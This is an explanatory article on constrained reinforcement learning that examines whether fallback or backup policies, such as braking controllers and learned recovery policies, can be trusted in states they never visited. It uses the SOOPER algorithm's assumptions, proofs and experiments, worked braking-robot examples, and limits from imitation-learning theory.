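# Can a safe fallback policy be relied on in states it never visited? Constrained reinforcement learning in real deployments

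## Constrained reinforcement learning and the fallback policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position and speed, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and training searches for a policy that maximises the total reward. Because an agent learning by trial and error may cause collisions before it learns to avoid them, safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent such harm, ideally during training as well as after it.

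One common design pairs a learner, which is still in training and has not been shown to be safe, with a fallback policy that engineers already trust (also called a safe prior, backup, baseline or guide policy). The learner acts until a switching rule predicts danger, and then the fallback takes over. This works only if the fallback can handle the states in which it takes over. Some of these may be off-trajectory states, which the fallback would never or almost never reach when acting alone from its usual starting points. How far the fallback can be trusted in such states depends partly on the definition of "safe", and the usual definition is fairly weak.

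### Safety as a budget on average cost

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost to the reward: each step incurs a cost $c(s,a)$, which is zero when nothing bad happens and positive when something does. The designer also sets a cost budget $d$. In the version that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

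$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. (The discount matters for safety too. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 200 counts for about 13% of a collision at the start.)

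Constrained reinforcement learning is appealing partly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the cost term has the same mathematical structure as the reward term, so the two are easy to combine. An algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, train on the difference with ordinary methods, and adjust the multiple until the policy meets the cost budget.

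But the constraint limits only the average cost over starting states. If a robot has ten equally likely starting positions and always collides from one of them, at a cost of 1, its expected cost is 0.1, and with a budget of 0.1 the policy counts as safe. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object that such a constraint allows any particular state to be unsafe and gives no way of knowing which ones are.

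The constraint also averages over chance outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy environment in which the agent can go left repeatedly, collecting one unit of reward and one of damage each time, or go right and collect no more of either. If damage must stay within five units with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right in every episode. If only the expected damage must stay within five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its average damage is also five, but that probability implies that one episode in six has no damage and roughly one in seven has more than ten units.

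Averages are reasonable for harms that add up, like wear on a gearbox. For collisions, people usually want something stricter, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues covers several options. One is to require that $c(s_t,a_t)$ stay below a threshold at every step with probability one, so that good episodes cannot offset bad ones. A milder option limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this constraint for a humanoid robot and a drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and they point out that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability, but the reverse is not true. A policy that enters an unsafe region in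 one of every thousand episodes, and then stays there for 500 steps, has only a 0.1% chance of entering the region in a given episode but an expected 0.5 unsafe steps per episode.

With a budget of exactly zero, the difference mostly disappears, because costs are never negative and so an average of zero allows no collisions. But such a constraint is hard to learn from. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) note in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that the training signal becomes sparse as violations become rare.

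Hao and colleagues also ran a test on a simulated car that must stop before a fixed obstacle. They trained their own method and four established ones that constrain expected cost, then ran each policy from the same 15 starting states. Three of the four established methods (PPO-Lag, P3O and CUP) failed to stop in time from at least one start. The fourth, CPO, stopped in time from all 15, although its task cost was on average 39% above the optimum. A policy trained with a constraint on expected cost can therefore behave well from every start, but the constraint doesn't require it to. Because the test used a single braking task and a fixed number of training updates, it's hard to say how much of the failure came from constraining only the average cost and how much from unfinished training.

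### Safe now, and safe from now on

Checking a constraint at every step leaves another gap, because a state can satisfy the constraint and still be hopeless. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraint at this moment, from the feasible set of a policy, which contains the states from which that policy keeps the constraint from then on. Writing $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$ for the safe set, the feasible set is

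$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{feas}}^{\pi}=\big\{s:\ \Pr{}_{\pi}\big(s_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for all } t\ge 0 \mid s_0=s\big)=1\big\}.$$

Researchers who work with cumulative costs, such as Ma and colleagues, similarly call a state feasible under a policy if the expected future cost from that state is at most $d$.

A small robot is driving straight at an obstacle. Its state is its distance $x$ to the obstacle and its speed $v$, and the state is safe now as long as $x>0$. The robot's fallback policy cruises at 1 m/s. If the robot is moving faster or the obstacle is close, the policy brakes at 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. A vehicle that slows at a constant rate $b$ travels $v^2/2b$ before it stops, so the fallback needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s. If it starts at 1 m/s with at least that much room, it never collides, and its expected cost is zero.

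The learner has found that driving at 4 m/s earns more reward. From that speed, the same brakes need 4 m to stop the robot, so the fallback must take over at least 4 m from the obstacle. Suppose it takes over at 3 m. It brakes at full force, and one second later the robot hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. Every state before the impact was collision-free, but during that second none was in the fallback's feasible set, the states with $x \ge v^2/4$.

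In this example no policy could have saved the robot at 3 m, but a policy's feasible set can also be smaller than physics allows. A gentler fallback that brakes at only 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, where full braking needs 1 m. If the gentler fallback takes over at 2 m/s with 1.5 m to go, the robot collides, though full braking would have stopped it in time. The safety of a handover therefore depends on the feasible set of the fallback on board, even when a better policy exists.

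For a trained policy, this set also depends on how well the training went. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on an emergency-braking task and mapped its feasible region, which started small and grew during training. After 50 training steps, the policy would drive into states where a violation was already inevitable and continue for some time before violating the constraint. After 10,000 steps, the trajectory they plot stayed within bounds.

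### What serves as a fallback

Control engineers call the whole arrangement a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a fallback policy that keeps the system in the safe set, a monitor that judges each action the task controller proposes, and an intervention scheme that overrides the actions the monitor rejects. The monitor and the intervention scheme together make up the switching rule.

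The simplest fallback is a hand-written controller. In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) let a robot learn to navigate on a tabletop, with a backup policy that takes control near the edge and turns the robot until it no longer faces the drop. They remark that engineers consider such policies easy to design. Braking is another natural choice. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a braking-based filter that tracks the stopping margin, which is the distance to the obstacle that would be left if the vehicle braked to a stop from now. For the robot above, at 4 m/s and 3 m from the obstacle, the margin is minus one metre. A simpler rule that always applied the brakes half a metre from the obstacle would work at the fallback's own speed but be almost useless at the learner's speed.

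When engineers cannot write down a good controller, they can train one. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, assumes a good deal about how the fallback behaves across all states. They train the fallback pessimistically, using previously logged data or a simulator, so that it should meet the cost budget under every model of the environment consistent with their prior knowledge. Other groups train a recovery policy, which is a fallback trained specifically to bring the system back from dangerous states.

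A human can also act as the fallback, as a safety driver does. Plisnier and colleagues list a human teacher among their sources of advice, and later work uses the term "mentor" for a person whom the agent can ask for an action. A person may recognise that a situation is strange, which a hand-written rule generally won't, but the person needs time to answer.

Calling a fallback policy safe does not mean it can recover the system from every state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy as one that keeps the system inside a known terminal set once it is there, and returns it from some neighbourhood of that set within a fixed time without leaving the safe set on the way. The definition does not require the policy to recover from every state that is currently safe.

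### What it means to query the fallback

Strictly, querying a fallback policy means getting the action it outputs for a given state. The word is also often used for estimating the future cost if the fallback took over in that state, and for actually running the fallback from there. These operations differ greatly in difficulty.

A fallback policy can usually supply an action even in a state it has never been near, because a policy is a function of the state and a program can evaluate it on any input of the right format. Some methods need only the policy's output. *The Actor-Advisor* multiplies the learner's action probabilities by the fallback's, so a fallback that puts all its weight on one action determines which action is chosen. In *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023), an expert labels the states the learner visits with the action the expert would take, and the learner trains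 to match those labels. Neither method requires the fallback or the expert to estimate what happens next.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows why that can go badly wrong. In its example, a car learns to drive near a cliff by imitating an expert. If the car drives straight off the edge, the expert recommends "go straight" from then on, which is useless advice but very easy to imitate. A method that scores only agreement with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

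The missing quantity is the expert's cost-to-go, the expected cost still to come if the expert takes over in a given state. For a fallback $\hat\pi$ in a CMDP, this is the expected discounted sum of future costs under $\hat\pi$ from that state. A switching rule also needs this quantity. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) makes the point more generally, with a safety guarantee that holds for any fallback, provided that the monitor can accurately predict whether the fallback will succeed. If the fallback is weak, the filter has to step in often and keep the system within a smaller region, but the system can still be safe as long as the prediction is accurate.

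Ross and Bagnell's algorithm bases the prediction on the expert's cost-to-go, which the expert can state directly or the algorithm can measure. To measure it, the learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries one exploratory action. The expert then takes control until the end of the episode while the algorithm records the cost. Repeating this over many episodes gives estimates for exactly the states that the learner visits, but it requires running the expert in those states, whatever the consequences. A simulator can be restarted after a crash, but on a real road, taking the measurement in a state where a crash is unavoidable means crashing a real car.

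The braking robot shows how different these requests can be. At 4 m/s, with the obstacle 3 m away, its fallback immediately returns "brake", which is the best action available because braking more gently would cause a harder impact. The cost-to-go in the same state is the full cost of a collision. That figure is not in the fallback's driving record, which contains only speeds up to 1 m/s and no collisions. An engineer could get it from the stopping-distance formula, from a model that is accurate at 4 m/s, or by running the fallback from that state and letting the robot hit the obstacle.

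## How a learning algorithm uses the fallback, and what it assumes

Wendl and colleagues presented the SOOPER algorithm at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It estimates the fallback's cost-to-go from a learned model of the environment, which avoids having to crash a car to measure it. This section examines SOOPER in detail because the paper states its assumptions formally, proves one theorem about safety and another about performance, and tests the method on a real race car. The two theorems assume quite different things about the fallback.

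SOOPER first trains the learner inside the model, where crashes do no harm. The learner then acts in the real environment for an episode. Before each action, the algorithm estimates the episode's total cost if the learner took that action and the fallback chose all the later ones. If the estimate is under budget, the learner takes the action. If not, the fallback takes over. At the end of the episode, the algorithm adds the new data to the model and trains the learner again before the next episode.

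### What the fallback has to satisfy

Wendl and colleagues put all their requirements on the fallback $\hat\pi$ into one assumption, which they number Assumption 4. It has three parts:

- From the usual starting states, the fallback meets the cost budget under every model of the environment that fits the prior knowledge.
- In every state, the fallback's cost-to-go is no higher than that of the optimal safe policy $\pi_c^*$, the policy that earns the most reward within the budget. In symbols, $V_c^{\hat\pi}(s)\le V_c^{\pi_c^*}(s)$ for all $s$, where $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the cost-to-go of policy $\pi$ from state $s$.
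- The fallback's actions include Gaussian noise, cut off at the limits of the allowed range.

Engineers can check the part of the assumption about starting states fairly well by running the fallback from typical starts in a range of simulators. Wendl and colleagues' project page describes the fallback as "known to be safe", which is reasonable for those states. The part about all states is much harder to check because it covers states the fallback has never visited and compares the fallback with an optimal policy that nobody has found yet.

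A fallback with a clean safety record can still fail the requirement that the condition hold in all states. Suppose the braking robot is moving at 4 m/s, 3 m from an obstacle, with room to swerve. If the optimal policy would steer around the obstacle, its cost-to-go in that state is zero. The fallback only brakes, so its cost-to-go is the cost of a full collision. It therefore violates the condition, even though it has never had an accident when driving on its own at 1 m/s.

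### Estimating the cost-to-go

After $n$ episodes, the model predicts a next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ for each state and action, with uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. Any dynamics within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the prediction count as plausible, where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the error bounds. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within these bounds for all states and actions.

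Ideally, SOOPER would compute the fallback's cost under the worst plausible model, but searching through all of them is intractable. Instead, the algorithm follows the model's central prediction and charges extra for uncertainty along the way:

$$Q_{c,n}^{\hat\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

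The first action is $a$, the fallback chooses all the later ones, and $\lambda$ sets how much uncertainty adds to the estimated cost. Familiar states add little to the estimate beyond their actual cost, while states with no data nearby add a lot.

Wendl and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the worst-case cost if the model is calibrated and

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_{\mathcal S}})\,\beta_N}{\sigma}.$$

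Here $d_{\mathcal S}$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the environment, and $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost of one step. The proof requires a large $\lambda$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and nine state variables, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times $1+\sqrt{d_{\mathcal S}}$ already comes to 396. When Wendl and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on a simulated task in which a cart must swing up a pole, smaller values gave more reward, so it is tempting to set $\lambda$ lower than the proof allows.

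In the theory, the error bounds follow from an assumption that the dynamics are smooth, with a known limit on their complexity. In the experiments, the algorithm trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as $\sigma_n$. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, though networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction.

### When the fallback takes over

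Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost of the episode so far. The learner's proposed action $a_t$ goes ahead only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_{c,n}^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

For example, suppose the budget is 25 and there is no discounting. The episode has cost 10 so far. The model predicts a further cost of 12 if the learner takes its action and the fallback then takes over, and the uncertainty penalty adds 4. The total is $10+12+4=26$, which is over the budget, so the fallback takes over immediately. Without the penalty, the total would have been 22 and the learner would have taken its action.

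If the fallback costs about 12 from here, the episode ends at about 22 and the handover was just cautious. If its true cost-to-go is 20, the episode costs 30, five over budget, even though the fallback took over exactly when the rule required it. In that case the estimate of 16 was below the true cost, so the model's error bounds must have been wrong somewhere along the fallback's path. A valid bound of 20 or more would have kept the learner out of this state once it had spent 5. The data from this episode may correct the model, but only in time for the next one.

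### What the safety theorem needs

The first theorem is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The proof follows an episode step by step. At the start, an immediate handover would stay within the budget because the fallback meets the budget from the starting states. Each time the learner acts, the check has already shown that a handover after that action would also stay within the budget. When a check fails, the fallback can still take over within the budget because the previous check passed.

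This works only if the estimate is a valid upper bound on the fallback's cost-to-go in every state the learner enters. The learner is supposed to enter unfamiliar states, and Wendl and colleagues point out that the rule lets it visit states and actions that the fallback would avoid. They therefore need a model that is calibrated over all states and actions, since nobody knows in advance where the learner will go or where the fallback will go from there.

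The safety proof does not compare the fallback with the optimal policy, and it uses only the part of Assumption 4 about starting states, although the theorem lists the whole assumption among its conditions. A fallback that is useless in most states therefore does not threaten safety, as long as the cost estimate accounts for its failures there. If the model correctly predicts that the braking robot will collide at 4 m/s and 3 m, the rule blocks the action that would have brought the robot to that state. This agrees with the general guarantee in *Human-AI Safety*, which also depends on accurate prediction.

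The proof also assumes that the fallback keeps control until the end of the episode, but the algorithm as printed repeats the test at every step and could hand control back. The proof also needs the fallback to stay within the limit from every starting state, whereas the CMDP constraint limits only the average over starting states.

Random outcomes cause a harder problem, which the proof doesn't seem to resolve. Suppose the model is perfect and the budget is 25. The learner proposes an action that leads, with equal probability, to a good state from which the fallback would cost nothing or to a bad state from which it would cost 40. The expected cost is 20, so the check passes. In the bad state, the fallback takes over and the episode costs 40. In the good state, the learner still has the whole budget and may take an action that costs 24. If it does, the average over episodes is 32, which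 is over the budget, because the check assumed that the good state would add no cost. This can't happen in a deterministic environment where the fallback stays within budget from every starting state. Requiring the check to pass for every likely next state, not only on average, would also prevent it.

### Training the learner to need the fallback less

Handovers to the fallback limit the cost but also reduce the reward, because the fallback is cautious. SOOPER therefore trains the learner on a modified planning problem inside the model. The episode ends as soon as the rule would trigger a handover, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. If the learner has earned 6 and the estimate is 3, the total reward is 9. Training would therefore favour a route that earns 12 without a handover. Ordinary reinforcement learning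 methods can solve this planning problem because it has no separate cost constraint.

Wendl and colleagues tested training without these early endings on the cart-and-pole task and a simulated race car. The learner then got no feedback about handovers, and costs stayed high. With the early endings, the number of handovers fell during training.

The training reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from these states shrinks the uncertainty penalty, so the learner can go further in the next episode. SOOPER therefore deliberately sends the learner to the edge of what the model covers, where the penalty is most likely to trigger a handover, so off-trajectory handovers are a normal part of learning.

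### What the convergence theorem needs

The second theorem is about regret, the total reward lost over $N$ episodes compared with using the optimal safe policy from the outset. Wendl and colleagues prove that

$$R(N)\le \mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data can still reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, the average loss per episode goes to zero and SOOPER converges to the optimum.

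SOOPER relies on the all-states condition to converge to the optimal policy. It can converge only if the switching rule eventually lets the learner follow that policy, so a handover to the fallback has to fit within the budget at every step of the optimal policy's path. The optimal policy itself fits within the budget, so a handover does too if the fallback would incur no more cost than the optimal policy from each state on that path.

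The paper makes the comparison for all states in Assumption 4, but refers to "all initial states" when it uses the assumption to prove Lemma 6. Initial states aren't enough, because the proof applies the comparison to the state that follows each step, which can be any state the optimal policy reaches. If the optimal policy drives at 4 m/s, those states include many that a fallback cruising at 1 m/s has never visited.

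In Remark 1, Wendl and colleagues explain that if the condition fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those that could hand over to the fallback at any step without exceeding the budget. For the braking robot, if a collision costs more than the budget, this means staying in states with $x\ge v^2/4$. At 3 m from the obstacle, the learner can't exceed about 3.5 m/s, even if it could swerve safely at 4 m/s. So a fallback that is weak in unfamiliar states makes the final policy slower, but not unsafe as long as the cost estimates are valid.

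(The proof needs something else from the optimal policy too. The regret bound divides by the smallest amount of budget that would be left over if the fallback took over from the optimal policy, at any step and after any history. The proof takes this amount to be positive. A policy that only meets the budget on average could run out of slack in an unlucky episode.)

Convergence also depends on the noise in the fallback's actions. Early in training, the rule blocks many of the optimal policy's actions because the model is uncertain about them, and blocked actions produce no data. The proof gets around this by using the fallback's randomness. Gaussian noise gives every allowed action some chance of occurring, so the data collected while the fallback acts will eventually cover the blocked actions too. How long this takes depends on how improbable those actions are under the fallback, and Lemma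 7 bounds the ratio by

$$C=p_{\max}\,(2\pi\sigma_a^2)^{d_{\mathcal A}/2}\exp\!\Big(\frac{D_{\mathcal A}^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the action noise, $d_{\mathcal A}$ is the number of action variables, $D_{\mathcal A}$ is the largest distance between two allowed actions, and $p_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the optimal policy's probability density. For a single action between $-1$ and $1$, $D_{\mathcal A}=2$. With noise of 0.5, the exponential factor is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. With noise of 0.1, it is $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. A car with steering and throttle has two action variables, which raises the factor at noise 0.5 to $e^{16}$, or about 9 million.

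The regret bound contains $C^2$, which the $\mathcal{O}$ notation hides. For a fallback with little noise, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence only after impractically many episodes. More noise improves the bound but makes the fallback worse, since a noise level of 0.5 is a quarter of the range from hardest braking to full throttle. A hand-written controller that always brakes fully has no noise, so the bound doesn't apply to it. None of this affects the safety theorem, and actual learning may be much faster than the worst case. But $C$ also appears in the theoretical weight of the exploration bonus. In experiments by Wendl and colleagues, an intermediate bonus worked best.

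### What the experiments tested

The main experiments used five simulated tasks, including the cart and pole, walking robots, navigation among hazards and a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback under altered physics, for example with a different pole length or motor strength, then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. The altered model of the race car left out the interaction between tyres and ground. They compared SOOPER with two standard methods for constrained problems and with SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy. All the methods started from the same trained policy. Across five random seeds, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task and earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget on a version of the cart-and-pole task in which the agent sees only small greyscale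 images.

These experiments mainly test whether the fallback copes with unfamiliar physics, and they test off-trajectory states only indirectly. The learner starts out behaving like the fallback and then diverges from it, so some handovers probably happened in states new to the fallback, and the recorded costs include what followed. But we can't tell from total costs how far those states were from the fallback's own paths, or whether the cost after each handover matched the estimate. A further test added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions between $-1$ and $1$, although the fallbacks had trained without any. SOOPER again met the constraint, which is good evidence of robustness to noise but leaves open how reliable the fallback is in off-trajectory states.

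The offline experiment comes closer to testing the fallback in states it never visited. Wendl and colleagues collected 2 million transitions (records of a state, an action and the next state) from a task in which a robot must reach a goal and avoid hazards. They trained the fallback on this fixed dataset alone, with a penalty for uncertainty. SOOPER then learned online from that starting point, stayed within the budget and outperformed the other methods. The fallback had no direct experience of states missing from the data, and online learning could well have led to some of them. But 2 million transitions from a single kind of task may already have covered most of the positions and speeds that mattered.

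The hardware experiment used a small remote-controlled race car, which SOOPER controlled 60 times per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its actuators and position measurements. The constraint penalised hitting a tyre, more heavily at higher speed, and also penalised leaving the arena. The fallback came from a simulator. Across five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout learning. It was also safe when the fallback came from 25,000 transitions recorded on the real car, about ten minutes of driving. This experiment is the most convincing, because a policy that earns twice the reward must be driving differently, and a real car doesn't share the simulator's errors. But it covers only one small arena with three fixed obstacles.

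Wendl and colleagues also compared their trained fallback with a hand-built one that only brakes. They halved the goal's radius in the navigation task, from 0.3 to 0.15, to make it harder to find. SOOPER used a fallback trained on the larger goal, while SAILR used the brake. Both learners started from the same trained policy. Braking kept the costs within the budget but slowed learning. Two more variants, in which the learner started from scratch, failed to converge within 200 episodes.

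A smaller goal changes the reward but not the hazards or the physics, so this comparison tests learning speed and gives little evidence about safety in new states. The brake may not be the only reason for the slower learning, since SOOPER and SAILR also use different switching rules. Braking has an advantage in off-trajectory states because it doesn't depend on training data from the state where it takes over.

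### Stronger and weaker assumptions

A stronger assumption about the fallback can make the prediction problem much easier. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent an emergency stop, an action that takes it from any state directly back to its initial state with probability one. The paper's algorithm, MASE, limits the cost of every single step. In each state, it finds the actions whose predicted cost, plus a margin for error, stays below the limit. If there are none, the agent uses the emergency stop before it exceeds the limit, and the learner receives a penalty for the action that led to that state.

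SOOPER has to predict the fallback's entire future, but MASE only has to predict the cost of the next action because its emergency stop handles everything after that. MASE's error margins must still be valid for all states and actions. Its safety theorem states only this condition, but the proof also assumes that having the emergency stop available guarantees safety when no action qualifies.

On two simulated navigation tasks, MASE stayed within the cost limit in every episode. Three comparison methods, one of which doesn't account for safety, broke the limit repeatedly, and a fourth broke it in some episodes. MASE's final reward was lower than theirs, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to emergency stops cutting exploration short. An emergency stop in a simulator is just a reset, but in a real deployment it may require a person to step in. They list this as a major limitation, especially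 in hazardous or remote places. Planetary exploration is one of their motivating examples, and nobody is on Mars to return a rover to its starting point. On an ordinary robot, the emergency stop is usually a brake, which has a limited feasible set like any other fallback.

A weaker requirement is that the fallback work only in a known set of states around the danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use a library of reset controllers, each of which takes over in a given set of trigger states and returns the learner to safety. The learner stays safe during training if the trigger states include every unsafe state and every state from which a single step can lead to an unsafe one. They mention aircraft stall prevention as a real system that comes close to this. When they tried resets that could not guarantee absolute safety,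 training was still three orders of magnitude safer than with existing methods.

The engineer still has to choose the trigger set well. A fixed zone that triggers braking half a metre from the obstacle is too small at 4 m/s, so the engineer needs to know how the robot brakes at the learner's speeds, at least near the obstacle.

The table below lists the assumptions roughly from weakest to strongest. The order isn't strict, because the engineer can know the cost-to-go without the fallback being safe everywhere, and vice versa.

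| Assumption | What it means for the braking robot | Where it is used |
|---|---|---|
| Safe from the starting states only | The fallback never collides if it starts at 1 m/s with at least 0.25 m of room. | Wendl and colleagues, for the start of the safety proof |
| Safe in a known set | The fallback never collides from any state with $x\ge v^2/4$, and the engineers know this boundary. | Turchetta and colleagues, for the trigger states |
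| Cost-to-go known everywhere, at least as an upper bound | The engineers can bound the cost of a handover at any speed and distance, including 4 m/s at 3 m. | Wendl and colleagues, for the rest of the safety proof |
| Safe everywhere, or at least no costlier than the optimal safe policy | In no state would the optimal policy cost less than braking, even where it could swerve. | Wendl and colleagues, for convergence to the optimum |
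| Emergency stop available in every state | At 4 m/s and 3 m from the obstacle, a single action puts the robot back at its start, undamaged. | Wachi and colleagues, for MASE |

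## Why a good safety record does not carry over to unvisited states

SOOPER's safety theorem assumes an upper bound on the fallback's cost-to-go in every state the learner enters. Engineers usually have only a record of the fallback running on its own, such as the hours driven and the number of collisions. A long, clean record is good evidence about the states it contains, but any conclusion about other states also requires an assumption about how they resemble the recorded ones.

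### Two environments with the same logs

Suppose a fallback runs alone from its usual starting states and never leaves a set of states $V$. Now imagine two environments, A and B, with the same starting states. Inside $V$, each of the fallback's actions has the same cost in both environments and leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. Outside $V$, the fallback recovers from every state at no cost in A and crashes from every state in B.

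The fallback never reaches a state where A and B differ, so it produces any given log $D$ with the same probability in both:

$$\Pr{}_A(D)=\Pr{}_B(D)\quad\text{for every log } D.$$

An engineer might design a test that reads the logs and returns "safe off-trajectory" or "unsafe off-trajectory". If the test returns "safe" for 95% of the logs from A, it also returns "safe" for 95% of the logs from B. A more sophisticated test or a longer log would have the same problem. For the braking robot, A could be a floor where the brakes work equally well at every speed, and B could be a floor where the wheels lock above 2 m/s.

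If the fallback leaves $V$ very occasionally, the logs from A and B differ only slightly. Suppose one episode in a million leaves $V$. The probability that at least one of 3,000 episodes does so is then about 0.3%, so the test's chance of returning "safe" can differ between A and B by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea to prove a limit on imitation learning. In imitation learning, a learner tries to match an expert from demonstrations without seeing any rewards. In states it has never visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action would lead, so it has to act arbitrarily. Engineers who wrote the fallback themselves know which action it picks in those states, but they still don't know where that action leads.

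### What 3,000 clean episodes establish

For the states that the fallback does visit, ordinary statistics apply. If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided future episodes come from the same distribution of states.

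A learner changes that distribution. Let $P$ be the distribution of states from which the fallback started in the test, and $Q$ the distribution of states in which it takes over from the learner. If no state is more than $w$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then

$$\Pr{}_Q(\text{failure})\le w\,\Pr{}_P(\text{failure}).$$

With $w=100$, the bound rises from 0.1% to 10%.

The failure rate can get that high. Suppose one starting state in a thousand has a wet floor, and the fallback always crashes there. The chance that 3,000 episodes all miss the wet floor is about 5%, so a clean record is possible. If the learner then finds a shortcut across the wet area and hands over there 100 times as often, one handover in ten ends in a crash. The engineer would need 300,000 clean episodes to bring the bound back to 0.1%. At $w=1000$ the bound reaches 100% and is useless. For states that never occur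 under $P$, no finite $w$ exists, so no number of episodes gives a bound.

In practice nobody knows $w$ either, because it depends on a learner that keeps changing. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, estimate how often a policy violates its constraints from sampled trajectories. They describe it as a trivial assumption that the trajectories sampled in training are representative of those in deployment. This is reasonable when the same policy runs from the same starting states, but much less so when a fallback takes over from a learner, since the learner is supposed to reach new states.

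### Fallbacks copied from data

Some fallback policies imitate a human driver or an older controller. The simplest way to make one is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to reproduce the expert's actions in the recorded states. The copy's actions determine which states it reaches next, so one mistake can take it to states where it makes more. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that this leads to a bound on total loss that grows with the square of the episode's length.

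Rajaraman and colleagues give an informal derivation. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step while it is on the expert's path. After its first mistake it is completely lost, and it loses one unit of reward at that step and at every later one. In an episode of $T$ steps, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$ and costs $T-t+1$. The expected loss is

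$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\ \le\ \min\{T,\ eT^2\}.$$

With $T=100$ and $e=0.001$, the bound is 10 and the sum itself is about 4.9. If the copy could recover immediately from every mistake, the expected loss would be only $eT=0.1$. So a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time can lose almost 50 times as much if it cannot recover. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the average loss at the same error rate is about 368 steps, over a third of the episode.

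This is a worst case, since a policy can recover from mistakes in many real systems. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that Ross and Bagnell's bound is tight for environments with just three states. But as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behaviour cloning has no loss in Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. They therefore prove a more general limit. For any learning method, there is an environment with $|\mathcal S|$ states in which the expected loss after $N$ demonstrations is at least of order $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$.

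The limit holds even for methods like DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which query the expert about states the learner visits. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) suggests getting around the limit by assuming more structure in the environment or by changing how the data are sampled.

This calculation starts the copy on the expert's path, where the error rate $e$ applies. A fallback that takes over from a learner may start in a state that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, it errs at every step, and the expected loss is all 100 steps rather than 4.9.

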